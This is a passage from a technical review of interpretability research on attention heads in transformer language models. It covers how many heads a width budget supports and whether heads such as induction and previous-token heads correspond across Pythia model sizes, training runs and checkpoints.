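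A head can become strong without any change to its own main weights. Before the training on long texts, the 0.6B models with the narrowest heads averaged four retrieval heads. When Tokui and colleagues repeated that training with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen, the average still rose to seven. For more heads to pass the test, other parts of the model must have changed what the heads received or how sharply they attended.

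### How many heads a fixed budget should make

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for models to have many heads, even if fewer, wider heads retrieve better. Suppose a layer has to learn to make each of $m$ items attend to one particular other item. The model represents each item as a vector of $D$ numbers. When $m$ is much larger than $D$, the vectors overlap, and each head picks up interference from the other items it handles.

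If a head of width $d$ serves $B$ items, the correct match has a strength proportional to $d$, while the interference is roughly

$$\frac{B}{D}\sqrt{d \log m}.$$

For the match to stand out, $d$ must be at least proportional to $(B/D)^2 \log m$. Dividing the items equally among $h$ heads gives $B=m/h$, so the total width of all the heads must be at least proportional to

$$h\left(\frac{m}{hD}\right)^2\log m = \frac{m^2}{hD^2}\log m.$$

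Doubling the number of heads therefore halves the total width required, until there are about $m/D$ heads, when each head is as narrow as it can usefully be. For 512 items and vectors of 64 numbers, that would be about eight heads, and a single head would need about eight times their combined width. Adler notes that this applies to one way of building the layer and doesn't rule out a better single-head design.

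In Adler's experiments with single attention layers, the best number of heads rose roughly in line with $m/D$. The heads were narrow, with a median width of 11 when the layer was just large enough for the task. Using several heads also helped in a full transformer layer with word vectors from GPT-2.

The theory predicts that the best number of heads depends on how many relations a layer stores compared with the width of its representation, not on the model's parameter count. If the number of relations stored per layer grows faster than the width, larger models should benefit from more heads. But the theory is about storing many different relations between items, so it gives little evidence about whether one general rule, such as copying what followed an earlier token, needs more heads. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with Tokui and colleagues' results. Adler's main experiments used contexts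 of 16 items, while the long-context tests used up to 262,144 tokens, where a head has to pick out the right position from far more distractors.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, tested what additional heads do when the total width is fixed. They trained small models with 4 to 16 heads per layer and a total width of 512. The models with 6 and 12 heads must have differed slightly, because 512 doesn't divide evenly by either number. They compared the average attention patterns of every pair of heads, scoring identical patterns as 0 and completely different ones as 1.

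| Heads per layer | Loss | Average difference between heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.86 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2.82 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 2.80 | 0.85 |

The heads became more different from one another as their number rose, which is evidence against added heads mostly duplicating existing ones. However, the loss improved by only about 2%, so the new patterns may not have been very useful. Kerce and Fox didn't remove heads to find out which mattered. Their design keeps the outputs of attention separate from those of the feed-forward blocks and limits how heads exchange information, so heads in an ordinary transformer may specialize differently.

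## Whether a head in a small model has a counterpart in a larger one

Suppose Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B each have six strong heads for some function. That would fit a stable core, but it wouldn't mean that the six heads are the same in both models. The models learned their weights from different random starting points and have different numbers of layers and heads, so nothing pairs a head in one with a head in the other. A claim that the core stays the same as models grow therefore needs a criterion for when heads in two models count as the same.

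### Five criteria

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which a head in one model might correspond to a head in another. The approach comes from neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell, so researchers compare cells by what they do, when they develop and what they connect to.

| Criterion | Two heads correspond if they | How induction heads do |
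|---|---|---|
| Function | do the same job | models of many sizes have them |
| Development | form at a similar point in training | similar timing |
| Position | are at a similar depth in the model | similar relative depth |
| Relations | work with the same kinds of component | they depend on previous-token heads |
| Configuration | occupy a similar region of weight space | no known test |

The last column gives Trott's own assessment. The final entry comes from *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, his plain-language essay on the same work, where he adds that there may be such a test that he doesn't know about.

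Trott considers function probably the only criterion that two heads must meet. The others add confidence that the match is more than superficial.

A head's layer is meaningful, but its number within the layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 2 and 5 along with all their weights would leave the model unchanged. A claim like "head 5 of layer 3 does induction" therefore can't carry over to another model, but "a head about a third of the way up does induction" could.

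Configuration is the hardest criterion to apply across sizes. Pythia 160M represents each token with 768 numbers and Pythia 410M with 1,024, so their weight matrices have different shapes and can't be compared entry by entry. One solution is to translate the weights into something both models share. Gould and colleagues' successor test, for example, turns a head's weights into scores for tokens.

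### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of the criteria, development and position, on previous-token heads. The test used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting points. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on sentences from ten English stories and scored every head by

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

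where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to the token before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. Trott then tracked the highest score in each model.

In all four sizes, the highest score rose sharply at about the same point in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

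Correlations this high are easier to get than they seem, because every curve starts low, rises once and stays fairly high. With 16 checkpoints, two curves that jumped abruptly at neighboring checkpoints around step 1,000 would still have a correlation of about 0.86. Up to that step, each checkpoint also comes at about twice the step number of the one before. The result therefore means that the heads form at step numbers within about a factor of two of each other, which is still good agreement for models whose sizes differ by a factor of 29.

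Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and faster, and their highest score ended up slightly higher. But Pythia 14M has 24 heads and Pythia 410M has 384, and the best of 384 will tend to score higher than the best of 24 even if heads in both models are equally likely to score well. The higher top score therefore doesn't show that a typical head in a larger model is better at attending to the previous token. It also doesn't show how many previous-token heads each model has.

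Position was less consistent. In Pythia 14M, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, the middle layers tended to have the highest scores, but agreement was fairly low. The results for position, unlike those for timing, also changed when Trott scored the heads differently.

Xu's results are similar. The most extreme previous-token head is in the fourth of 12 layers in Pythia 160M and the sixth of 24 in Pythia 410M, so its relative depth matches better than its absolute depth. In the GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, it is in the seventh of 12 layers. These results come from one version of each model, and the head could be in a different layer after another training run.

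The main limitation is that Trott measured only attention. No one removed these heads to see what they contribute, so the experiment didn't test function, the only criterion Trott considers necessary.

### How much heads differ between models of one size

To interpret a mismatch between heads in a small and a large model, we need to know how well heads match between models of the same size. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for 26 small model designs, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained most designs 50 times from different random starting points, and the two largest five times each.

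They gave all the models the same 100 prompts and recorded how much attention each head paid from every token to every other. They then compared heads using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. For each head $h$ in model $m$, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other $N-1$ models and averaged the results:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j}\; \overline{\cos}\left(A_h^{(m)}, A_j^{(n)}\right).$$

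Here $j$ runs over the heads in that layer of model $n$, and the bar means an average over prompts.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Most of the deeper designs had a similar dip in their middle layers. When Bali and colleagues searched every layer for a match, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads matched a head at about the same depth, although the best match for a middle-layer head was often a layer or more away.

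The scoring method could explain part of the dip. Heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer more than middle-layer heads do. If all eight heads in a layer look alike, each has eight chances of a close match in the other model. Two heads can also match the same head in the other model, so a high score doesn't prove that every head has its own counterpart.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but the measure itself causes part of that drop. The first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads are identical there. If each head puts all its attention on a single token at every later position, and the two heads never attend to the same one, their similarity on a text of $n$ tokens is $1/n$, which is 0.20 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

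The training method also affects how well heads match. Bali and colleagues trained every design again with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In the deeper models, heads then matched better between versions, while the quality of predictions barely changed. Two model families could therefore differ in how consistent their heads are only because their developers trained them differently.

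Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time to see whether the unstable ones matter. In deeper layers, the heads with the poorest matches tended to be more important than others in the same layer. If this is right, the most important heads may also be the hardest to match. But they describe the correlations between poor matching and importance as small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

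Poorly matched heads can still produce similar results. Bali and colleagues found that the running representation the heads write to was more consistent between versions than the heads were. They used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

### Six versions of one model

Xu's six versions of the 51-million-parameter model had the same design but learned the same task with different sets of heads.

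| Version | Heads selected | Layers, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 and 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 and 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6, 7 and 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 6, 7 and 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 and 8 |

Some positions appear in more than one set, and head 13 of the last layer is in three. Across all pairs of versions 2 to 6, the sets share 5 positions in total. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the 48 heads in the last three layers, would share about 5.2. The overlap is what we would expect if a head's number within its layer were arbitrary.

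Xu's method of selecting heads does not fully explain the difference between the first version and the others. Removing the first version's heads at the second version's positions had no effect. Even removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered the first version's accuracy only from 99.5% to 94.1%.

Removing the heads at the first version's four positions damages the second version, probably because removing almost any four first-layer heads would damage it. Xu concludes instead that both versions use those four heads. But there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from a layer of 16, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if two separately trained models used the same four. According to the caption of an accompanying plot, removing another version's heads has no effect, which contradicts the reported damage.

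All six versions perform the same function, five of them at a similar depth. If heads in two versions of one model correspond only this loosely, we shouldn't expect a closer match between a small model and a large one.

### Roles that pass from head to head

Even within one model, a role can move from one head to another during training. Tigges and colleagues tracked Pythia 160M over its 300 billion training tokens. One head in the fifth layer began copying the right name in indirect object identification after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, in the sixth layer, faded near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took on more of the same behavior. Performance on the tasks stayed steady.

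A single model's successor head is in a different position late in training than it was early on, so requiring counterparts to share a position would rule out this match. Function and relations to other heads are much more reliable criteria. In Pythia 160M, indirect object identification starts with induction heads, which detect the repeated name. Inhibition heads then steer the name-copying heads away from that name, and the name-copying and copy-suppression heads adjust the final scores.

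For each step, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the kind of head expected to perform it and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disrupting everything that could have performed it. The share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. These shares didn't change abruptly when individual heads gained or lost a role. They were also high in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

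This is good evidence that the same procedure recurs across sizes, but not that the same heads do. Tigges and colleagues identified the heads afresh at each checkpoint by testing what they did, so they counted whichever head had the role at the time. They also worked out the procedure in Pythia 160M and then looked for it in larger models. A share of 50% or 60% is low enough that a larger model could easily have an additional route that the smaller one lacks.

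Their results also support the developmental criterion, and their tests measure more than attention to the previous token. The name-copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training across model sizes, while the models were learning the task or just before.

The components of a circuit seem to change less during training in larger models. Tigges and colleagues compared each circuit's components with those at earlier checkpoints and found generally higher and steadier overlap in larger models. The comparison includes feed-forward blocks, though, so it doesn't show that heads in particular keep their roles for longer.

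### Heads copied from a smaller model

The most direct evidence that a large model's heads come from a small one's is in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, where the researchers could trace each head back through training. Their 3-billion-parameter model began with four layers of 16 heads. Eight times during training, they copied the middle four layers and inserted the copies directly after the originals. An eight-layer model with layers 0 to 7, for example, became

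$$0,\,1,\,2,\,3,\,4,\,5,\,2,\,3,\,4,\,5,\,6,\,7.$$

The copies started with the same weights as the originals and the same optimizer record of recent updates to each weight, then trained separately. The final model had 36 layers and 576 heads. The baseline had the same final design but started with all 36 layers, and it trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

The final model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original model, and two of those four account for ten of the twelve. Both were in the third layer and already had a strong induction pattern before the first copying. This method leaves nine versions of each original head in the final model, counting the head itself, so these two have 18 versions, or 3% of all heads. If ancestry made no difference, we would expect fewer than one of those 18 among the top twelve.

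The two ancestors may not have developed independently. They are heads 9 and 10 of their layer, and the model uses grouped-query attention with four query heads per group, so they probably share keys and values.

Copies don't always keep their rank. Eight of the 18 fell outside the top twelve, including one of the two originals, which still scored high but ranked below three of its copies. The other two heads in the top twelve descend from heads that scored low at first and developed the pattern later.

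Inheritance was weaker for function-vector heads. The twelve strongest trace back to eight ancestors, and two of those ancestors account for six of the twelve. These heads form later in training than induction heads, so there were probably fewer chances to copy them once they worked.

The baseline's strong induction heads don't repeat across layers in this way, but the researchers trained each model only once.

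This is a special case because the researchers copied layers from the smaller model into the larger one, giving it counterparts of the smaller model's induction heads. Derived models inherit retrieval heads from their base in a similar way. Being copied from another head isn't one of Trott's five criteria, and a copied head isn't guaranteed to meet any of them, since it can lose its function.

### What separately trained models can show

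Each Pythia size started from its own random weights, so no head in Pythia 6.9B comes from a head in Pythia 160M, and these models can't be used to test whether larger models inherit heads from smaller ones. Researchers can still measure how much each model reuses its heads across tasks and compare the results between sizes, because this doesn't require matching heads between models.

Researchers can also test whether a role recurs by checking for heads that do the same job, form at a similar time and work with the same kinds of component. For separately trained models, a stable core can only mean that a similar number of heads fills the role. A fair test would repeat the count in several versions of each model size, because a difference between sizes means little unless it is larger than the difference between versions. The nine versions that Trott used would allow this test for models of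 up to 410 million parameters.

Bali and colleagues' similarity measure could also work across model sizes. Attention patterns cover the same tokens however wide a model's heads are, if the models share a tokenizer, as these Pythia models do. Researchers could match heads in Pythia 160M with heads in Pythia 410M, then compare the similarity scores with those between two versions of Pythia 160M. They would have to search the same number of heads in each comparison, because the larger model offers more chances of a close match.
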